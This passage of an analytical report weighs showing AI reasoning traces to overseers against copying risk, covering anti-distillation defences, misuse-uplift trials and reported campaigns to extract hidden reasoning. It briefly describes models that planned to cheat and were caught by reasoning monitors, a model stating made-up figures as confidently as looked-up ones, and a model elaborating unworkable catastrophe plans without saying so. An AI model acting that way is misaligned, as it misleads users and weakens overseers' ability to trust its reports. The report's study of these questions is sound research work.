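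Thousands of such nudges add up to changes that readers notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* prints a trace that breaks down into "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found traces that switched language partway through and others that reached the right answer through incoherent reasoning. An overseer can't use a trace like that. The method also made generation more than three times slower in their tests, because the stand-in models have to run alongside the teacher.

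Ding and colleagues' method, called PART, leaves the teacher alone and rewrites the finished trace. Besides putting conclusions before their justifications, it removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words tell a reader very little, but students find them hard to predict, so they weigh heavily in training. The squared size of the correction that a token triggers in the student's output scores is

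$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only two possible tokens, a correct prediction at 0.9 gives 0.02, and one at 0.01 gives 1.96, about a hundred times as much. Removing the self-talk removes many of these large corrections.

In a small survey of 31 questionnaires, most people judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. The survey measured how much information the traces seemed to contain, but didn't test whether readers could find mistakes in them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the rewriting with about 4 per cent extra computation.

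Students trained on the rewritten traces scored moderately lower. The average score across tests in mathematics, coding and science fell from 60.8 to 49.8 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter student, and from 69.8 to 63.7 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME, the larger student scored 46.9 per cent instead of 54.2. It probably still learned a great deal from the rewritten traces, because a closely related model of the same size scored only 26.7 per cent before Muennighoff and colleagues trained it on a thousand traces.

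*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses in student accuracy. A second model rewrites each trace to keep its meaning but train students badly. Another model proposes instructions for the rewriting, and the researchers score each by how far it lowers the accuracy of test students. With the best instruction, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 13.6 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 74.9 per cent after training on the original traces. Antidistillation sampling brought the student down to 30.5 per cent but also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 25 points. With rewriting, the accuracy of the teacher's answers rose by 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH.

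That rise is a reason for caution, because the 120-billion-parameter rewriter was correcting mistakes made by the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A developer protecting its best model has no far better model to do the rewriting. The main experiments also had no human readers, so it is unknown whether people can still check the rewritten traces.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* presents a method that only deletes sentences from the reasoning trace and leaves the final answer unchanged. It removes up to 30 sentences that later parts of the trace draw on heavily, as measured by the model's internal attention, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks. As the deletions increase, students do worse, but the quality of the trace also falls. A model rated the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness on a five-point scale. On MATH, the originals scored 4.62, traces with five deletions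 4.34 and traces with twenty deletions 3.00. On the shorter GSM8K solutions, twenty deletions lowered the score from 4.89 to 1.16.

These deletions would especially hurt overseers who monitor a model's conduct, because a model is likely to reveal that it intends to cheat when it states plans and doubts. The model that considered a "fudge" in OpenAI's tests did so in such a sentence. Someone checking a sum can do without "Maybe there is an easier way", but a developer who used this method, or to a lesser degree PART, would need to keep the original trace for overseers who monitor conduct.

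Dao and colleagues tried to adapt antidistillation sampling so that it doesn't garble the text. They train a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so no stand-in model has to run while the teacher writes, and they penalise the add-on for straying far from the teacher's usual choices. The add-on slows generation by about a fifth. When the teacher scored around 79 per cent on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7 per cent, compared with 50.8 per cent under antidistillation sampling. A model also judged the text more fluent than antidistillation sampling's.

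Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. In a blind audit, 36 of 50 traces from the new method were strictly valid, compared with 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer would find faulty reasoning in more than a quarter of the new method's traces, but the audit included no unaltered traces, so it can't show how many faults the teacher makes anyway. The copier could also weaken the defence simply by discarding the fifth of the traces that were least predictable to its own model. This raised the student's score at the strongest setting from 34.2 to 44.6 per cent.

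### After reinforcement learning

The main experiments on PART, trace rewriting, sentence deletion and the trained add-on all stop after the student has imitated the text. Javaheri and colleagues showed in their summary experiments how much can change afterwards, and they ran the same kind of test on antidistillation sampling. The teacher was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. At low, mild and high strength, the defence reduced the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent respectively.

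Right after distillation, the defence looked effective because a student trained on poisoned traces did worse than one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students with low and mild poisoning had almost caught up with the one trained on clean traces, and all three did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Only the high setting did lasting damage, which the researchers attribute to the teacher being very bad at that setting. They consider even the low setting's drawbacks too great for a developer to use it.

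The test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even clean traces helped this student very little. In the team's main comparison, distilling clean traces before reinforcement learning added only 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so poisoned traces could hardly have made much difference. A Llama student would have been a fairer test of the defence, since it gained more than six points from distillation.

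Javaheri and colleagues also argue more generally, without relying on this experiment, that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough for someone to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. The reconstruction only has to be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. The argument applies most strongly to methods like PART, which explicitly aim to keep the information in the trace. If a reader can see which conclusion follows from which steps, a cheap model can probably restore the usual order.

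On the defenders' side, Ma and colleagues tested a copier who paraphrases the rewritten traces before training on them, and the students got even worse. That is evidence that the easiest way to undo the defence fails, but their software only reworded the text and didn't try to solve the problems again with the trace as a hint. They acknowledge that their work concentrates on imitation and that other kinds of distillation need testing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* goes further in its theory, which requires a defence to hold against the best training method available to the copier. That could include reinforcement learning, but the main experiments don't try it.

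Defenders can also argue that forcing copiers to pay for reinforcement learning, the most expensive part of training a model to reason, may deter those with small budgets. It would be less of a deterrent to a rival laboratory, which would want to run reinforcement learning anyway because it gives better results.

Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in defences that work on whole batches of responses. *Hiding in Plain Sight* mentions one in which the teacher makes linked random choices when different accounts ask similar questions. Each user gets an ordinary trace, with nothing removed or reordered, but someone who pools traces from many accounts should get less varied training data.

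## Studies of what people gain from AI explanations, including misuse trials

All of these defences target student models, and a person who reads an altered trace may still learn from it. How much people learn from AI is easiest to measure in board games. Programs have played better than people for years, thousands of recorded games show how people played before and after programs overtook them, and helping people play better does no harm.

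### Go players before and after they could see the analysis

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Other professionals could study its moves but had to guess the reasons for them. In October 2017 a second strong program, Leela Zero, came out as open-source software. It showed players its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and a predicted continuation of the game.

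Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to compare learning from moves with learning from analysis. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between 2014 and 2020, and had Leela Zero judge each one. Their measure is

$$\Delta = V(\text{position after the program's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move}),$$

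where $V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would have left a 50 per cent chance and the player's move left 47, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.5.

The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the program's reasoning, not just its moves.

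They also used military service as a natural experiment. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and players had little access to the programs while serving. Serving players showed no clear improvement after Leela Zero's release, while players with access improved. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from something that affected every professional. But serving players could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time to study, so they might have fallen behind anyway.

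The release of Leela Zero also let players put any position to the program as often as they liked, whereas AlphaGo's moves were available only for the games it had played. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that this direct access let players learn from a huge number of examples. Players might have improved just as much with a program that gave them unlimited moves and no analysis. The dates can't show whether this is true, because players got the analysis and the unlimited access at the same time.

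The improvement in the first 50 moves may also partly reflect memorisation, because early positions recur from game to game and players can memorise the program's replies. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to learn much about them. Better openings are therefore weaker evidence of capability transfer than a better middle game would be. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 749,190 moves, also found the largest gains early in the game, and found that players' choices had moved closer to the program's. Copying probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, as *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) attributes part of it to players making more novel moves.

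### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

A small chess experiment did test people on new problems. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that human players might lack. They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself, for patterns that corresponded to plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions in which each idea mattered.

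Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2,700, which puts them among the strongest players in the world. The experiment had three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated.
3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles based on the same ideas.

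| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages rest on few puzzles. Each grandmaster saw 12 or 16 in each of the three phases, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra puzzles. Nobody took both tests without seeing the calculations in between, so an easier second set could also explain the gains. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then rejected it.

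In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that left a lasting weakness, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. AlphaZero supplied only moves, but the grandmaster saw the point at once and called the idea clever. Seeing it took years of experience with such weaknesses, and a beginner shown the same moves would miss it.

The same player had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea, then solved two of the four new ones. Based on the percentages, the four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. They seem to have learned something, but they still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even though their comments show they understood many of AlphaZero's plans. People can evidently follow and even admire a line of reasoning well before they can reliably produce one like it. The experiment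 can't show how much the calculated lines contributed, because no grandmaster saw AlphaZero's moves without them.

### How misuse trials work

Because it would be unethical to teach volunteers a dangerous skill and then test them on it, researchers who study misuse use harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind, or ask people for written plans that nobody carries out. They usually assign some participants to work with a model and the internet, and others to work with the internet alone. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model's help. It doesn't measure learning, because participants keep the model until the end. Trials with novices test whether a model can make up for missing training, while trials with scientists test how much it adds to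 the training they already have. Developers often remove the model's refusals so that the trial measures what the model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked four hours a day on five tasks. The researchers gave them equipment and goals but no instructions, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure, set in advance, was whether a participant completed all three central tasks.

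Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) managed this, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no effect on its main measure, but the data are compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

Nearly everyone had expected higher success rates. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting 19 per cent of participants to succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions beforehand from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Their forecasts were 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per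 cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. On the task where models seemed to help most, 69 per cent of the assisted group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the assisted group than of the others reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. The estimated effect on a typical task was 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

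These figures are for mid-2025 models used by people with four hours' training in how to use them. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that four new leading models came out during the trial, and cautions that trials like this may underestimate what people could do after more practice with the models.

### Novices at a computer

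The effects are much larger when the work is done entirely on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, were each assigned to do a computing task either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

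Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On one set of problems, the models made no clear difference. People averaged 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explains the method. They suspect that participants could therefore read about the method instead of searching for it, which left the models little to add. If they are right, a good explanation written by people helped about as much as access to several of the leading models. But some models also refused part of this task, and the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions to participants.

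The models often did better without a human. On one set of questions they scored 0.49 alone, while novices using them scored 0.25. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and their submissions often contained text that a model had written. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from participants passing on the models' answers, as the Anthropic engineers did with the exploit a model finished overnight.

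### Scientists in developers' trials

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a hazardous laboratory procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
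|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a comparison group of six who had only the internet, but no one produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. The groups were small, so the figures are rough. The biologists with Opus 4.5 did better than those with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three. The model working alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, which again suggests that people were mostly passing on its output.

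In a second trial, which had no comparison group, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for causing a catastrophe. The graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that was also likely to succeed. Several participants had started from unworkable ideas, and the model had elaborated on them without pointing out that they wouldn't work.

Two months later Anthropic reported on a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Seven chemists with the model did significantly better at a hazardous planning task than three who had only the internet, but a comparison group of three is too small to measure the size of the difference reliably. Five teams, each with a biologist, a specialist in operations and an expert in using AI, also wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

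The strongest result came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without one beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

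When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, for a system card published in September 2026, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists from the generalists. Both exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge, but every team had the model, so neither exercise shows how much it helped.

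### Answers or explanations

None of these trials separates the effect of an explanation from that of a bare answer. Everyone in the assisted groups could ask the model for instructions, reasons or finished work, and most of them probably asked for all three within the same hour.

When Zhang and colleagues asked participants which kind of help had been most useful, 35 per cent chose explanations of concepts and 12 per cent chose help with finding errors. But in a model's analysis of the written answers, major corrections of errors were 37 percentage points more common with AI help, while people's own explanations were not significantly more common. The researchers suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanation does. However, the interval around the 37-point estimate runs from 6 to 67, and a model's analysis of written answers is only indirect evidence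 of what helped people.

A good explanation helps people find errors, so explaining and correcting errors aren't really rivals. Suppose a recipe tells a first-time baker to let the dough rise for an hour. In a cold kitchen the dough will hardly have grown by then, and a baker who follows the recipe will get a dense loaf. If the recipe adds that yeast needs time to fill the dough with gas, and more time in the cold, the baker can see that something is wrong and wait. The explanation will also help the baker with other bread recipes.

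In one of Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but they didn't request the right ones any more often. The researchers note that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or to ask the next question. Anthropic observed the same pattern with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while other users carried them forward.

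Oversight and capability seem hardest to separate when an explanation covers what each step of a plan should achieve. An overseer needs to understand this to judge whether the plan would work, and a novice whose attempt has failed needs the same understanding to find the step that went wrong. Every protocol in Anthropic's trial had at least two critical failures, so a malicious team might gain more from an explanation that exposed those failures than from another protocol. The team would still have to fix them, and the explanation would have to be correct. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it stated figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or made them up, and that they could tell which only by recalculating them.

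### What text can't convey

In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. Anthropic likewise warns of a significant gap between having a protocol, even a perfect one, and carrying it out.

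It is hard to predict how much protection this gives. Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor at the bench, but more than half of the novices without models succeeded at it. These novices had much more trouble choosing the right materials from a long list, which mostly requires knowledge.

A reasoning trace is text, so showing it to overseers probably does little for anyone's manual skill. Computer security requires no laboratory work, so someone who understands how Claude found the GhostScript flaw can try the method on another program the same afternoon. The laboratory results give little indication of how often that would succeed. People also don't have to learn from the text themselves, because they can train a model on it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and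 colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs recovered about 40 per cent of the gap between that open model and an unrestricted leading model in a hazardous field.

### A trial that could separate them

Researchers could directly test whether reasoning that helps people check a model's work also teaches them to do that work themselves. They could use a harmless task, such as finding bugs in ordinary programs.

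1. Assign people at random to one of four groups. The first three study the same solved problems, with the answers alone, with the answers and a reasoning summary, or with the answers and the full trace. The fourth studies an ordinary textbook for the same length of time.
2. Make some of the solutions wrong, and ask the first three groups to judge each one. This measures how well people can check.
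3. Take all the material away and give everyone new problems, once on the same day and again a month later. This measures capability transfer.

Two differences then matter,

$$C = c_{\text{trace}} - c_{\text{answer}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L = s_{\text{trace}} - s_{\text{answer}},$$

where $c$ is the share of solutions that a group judges correctly and $s$ is its score on the new problems. Suppose that traces raise correct judgements from 60 to 80 per cent, while the score on new problems stays at 40. Then $C$ is 20 points and $L$ is zero, and people can check this kind of work without learning to do it. If both rise together, the second premise holds for human readers of this material. The same calculation for summaries would show whether some shorter text gives most of the checking for less of the learning.

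Existing studies contain only pieces of this design. OpenAI's time-limited checkers, for example, took no test on new problems.

The trial would need more people than most of those above. If 40 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another would pass the final test, the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.55 - 0.40)^2} \approx 170$$

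people in each group, or about 680 in all. Hong and colleagues had 77 per group. Their trial cost 1.9 million dollars, according to METR, and took four people more than a year, but much of that effort went into designing laboratory tasks and running them. A study in which people read solutions on a screen for a few days should be a good deal cheaper per person. Its result would still need care when applied to dangerous subjects, where researchers can't run the final test.

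## What happened when deployed models showed or hid their reasoning

The third premise of the argument for a conflict is that reasoning written for overseers also reaches people from whom the developer wants to withhold the capability. They must obtain a trace before they can learn from it or train a model on it. Since 2024, AI companies have shown their models' reasoning, hidden it, and accused rivals of taking it anyway, so there is now some evidence about whether this premise holds.

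### Hiding traces, showing them and hiding them again

When OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but hid the full trace. OpenAI wanted to monitor the trace for problems such as signs that the model was manipulating the user. This meant not training the trace to follow company policy, and OpenAI didn't want to show users a trace without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It did not mention the danger of copies without safeguards, which developers now emphasise.

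In January 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning trace to anyone who used it. The licence allowed others to train on the model's outputs, and many did, including the chip company Nvidia, which trained its OpenReasoning models on R1's traces.

Google and Anthropic also showed reasoning traces at first. Muennighoff and colleagues got their thousand examples from a Google model whose reasoning was visible. In May 2025 both companies switched to summaries, although Anthropic initially shortened only the longest traces and let customers request the full ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* now says that companies with reasoning models typically hide the full reasoning.

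When developers showed traces, other people collected them and trained on them, often with permission. Hiding traces may not stop a capable rival, though. R1 appeared only four months after o1. DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, raised its base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It added such solutions later, when it built R1. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. If this account is right, the most useful thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI may have been the news that this kind of reinforcement learning works. Gidney similarly warned that announcing a hidden circuit helps others find it.

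### The reported copying campaigns

The US government and several American companies, by contrast, have reported attempts to copy models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt that summer to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. Earlier that month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had issued a joint advisory about large-scale copying by Chinese firms. Google has also reported a campaign, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS.

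| Who reported it | Whom they accuse | Scale | What the collectors sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Coding, tool use, computer vision and, later, reasoning traces |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
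| OpenAI | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts over two days in late July | Hidden reasoning |
| Google | No named company | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese companies | Billions of tokens since late 2024 | Reasoning, coding, writing and other skills |

Reasoning traces are a small part of the copying Anthropic reported. MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted, and the only targets listed for MiniMax are coding and tool use. Customers have to see the finished code, so hiding the reasoning trace wouldn't keep that code from a copier. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a copier can use those grades as rewards for reinforcement learning without any explanation of them.

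The campaign against OpenAI was far smaller, with 16,000 prompts compared with 13 million exchanges, but it aimed directly at reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. Even a small set of responses could still be useful, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only a thousand traces. OpenAI describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which leaves open whether anyone trained a model on what they obtained.

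### How firm the accusations are

Anthropic gives the most detail about how it identified the companies. It matched network addresses and request data, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and compared MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence, but it hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matching.

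OpenAI links only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and is unsure whether the rest is connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to provide any, citing security.

The agencies make the broadest claim, that copying is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They list models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. But the list includes Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, after R1 had come out, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released that August and September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but copying those models can't explain how the original R1 learned to reason. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released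 for anyone to download, with its reasoning visible.

Some support comes from outside the companies and agencies. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, who suggest that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai may have used hidden reasoning from American models as training data. Neither company has confirmed this.

The accused and the Chinese government have rejected the charges. In April 2026 the White House sent federal agencies a memo about what it called "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*). In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, its new flagship.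 China again insisted that its industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Several researchers noted the lack of evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin attributed K3's performance to original work on the model's architecture. The Chinese business report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) adds that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, pointed out that K3 appeared about two weeks after Fable and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

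Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs. The timeline doesn't rule out that Moonshot used those outputs in the last stage of training, when a modest number of good examples can matter, or that it used earlier Claude models for longer. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The late-July surge in the OpenAI campaign came after K3's release, so it can't have contributed to that version.

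### What the defences achieved

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from "early evidence" that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The figure refers to reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Distillers who get less reasoning can still collect answers and code.

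The estimate also misses any reasoning that distillers collect by a route Anthropic doesn't recognise. If some distillers have moved to a competitor's model, Anthropic's figure improves even though the copying continues elsewhere. The reasoning that distillers still collect may also be useful. If a company had been collecting 10 billion reasoning tokens, a 99 per cent cut would leave it with 100 million, or 20,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each.

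*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that students learn more from exact traces. But 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is lost when traces are summarised. Training on summaries would have produced more than half of the improvement from full traces if the student started at 60 per cent, but only about a sixth if it started at 70.

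In OpenAI's internal tests on its own models, attempts to obtain protected reasoning succeeded an average of 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). O’Shei specifies that these attempts targeted reasoning from earlier prompts in a conversation. For the request the model is currently answering, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news brief.

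For someone who needs thousands of traces, that is a large change. At the old rate, 16,000 attempts would yield

$$16{,}000 \times 0.54 = 8{,}640$$

successes, and at the new rate,

$$16{,}000 \times 0.002 = 32.$$

The calculation assumes that real copiers do no better than OpenAI's testers. The testers could only try attacks they had thought of, and copiers will look for others. A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to someone who wants just one dangerous passage. If each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI blocks the account first.

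Neither company's figure measures how much capability the defences keep from a rival, which depends on what a student model can learn from the output that remains visible. If a student learns about as much from rebuilt summaries as from full traces, as Javaheri and colleagues found for hard mathematics, even blocking all access to the traces achieves little. Blocking access probably matters more for software, where both companies found that students learn more from full traces.

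### What users and researchers lost

A customer who runs a coding agent overnight is also an overseer, and often the only one who knows what the agent was supposed to do. O'Shei argues that these customers pay for the reasoning and need it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going astray. OpenAI's experiments support his argument, since monitors caught far more cheating when they could read the reasoning trace. Customers get a summary, but nobody has measured how much of that benefit a summary preserves.

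The defences also affect honest users. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, that customers pay for blocked requests, and that some developers have had to change their software. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service handling 10 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to measure a model's reasoning might look like a distiller. If a company altered her responses without telling her, she wouldn't know that her measurements were wrong.

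Researchers have already had to work around hidden traces. Roytburg and colleagues' legibility ranking covers only open models, so it omits the leading commercial models that overseers most need to understand. Javaheri and colleagues could study full traces from commercial models only because of a security weakness. As companies fix such weaknesses, outsiders without special access will have to rely on developers' reports of how monitorable their models are. Those reports include unfavorable results, such as the decline OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't repeat the tests that use the trace.

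### Safety or commercial advantage

Developers say they hide reasoning traces mainly for safety, because copies may lack the original model's safeguards. If the copier publishes its model, anyone can use it. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, copied the cyber abilities of leading American models. It also says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities.

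The commercial reading is just as easy to support. In 2024, OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its model's reasoning. CNAS, which favours strong action against copying, observes that American developers' business depends on having better models than their competitors. The companies' terms have long forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models, even when the subject is harmless or the competitor has excellent safeguards.

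Anthropic points out that it has lost meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. This shows that it takes copying seriously, but a company protecting its lead would do the same. CNAS concludes that a developer loses more by helping a competitor than by refusing the sales. Governments have a further motive, since the agencies warn of a threat to American "technological leadership", which would concern them even if every Chinese model had strong safeguards.

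Both motives are probably at work, and a company's statements won't reveal their proportions. Its choices in cases where the motives pull apart would be better evidence:

- A company concerned only with safety should be willing to show traces in subjects where copying is harmless, such as olympiad geometry, once it can separate them reliably from dangerous ones.
- It should treat a copier with strong safeguards more leniently than one with none, even if the first is the more serious competitor.
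- It should keep hiding dangerous traces when showing them would bring in customers.

The first of these is currently hard to apply. Skill at ordinary programming carries over to finding vulnerabilities, so a company could hide much harmless reasoning in good faith. Internal records of why a company chose summaries and what it expected to lose by showing traces would be more informative than the policy itself.

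### How much rivals gained

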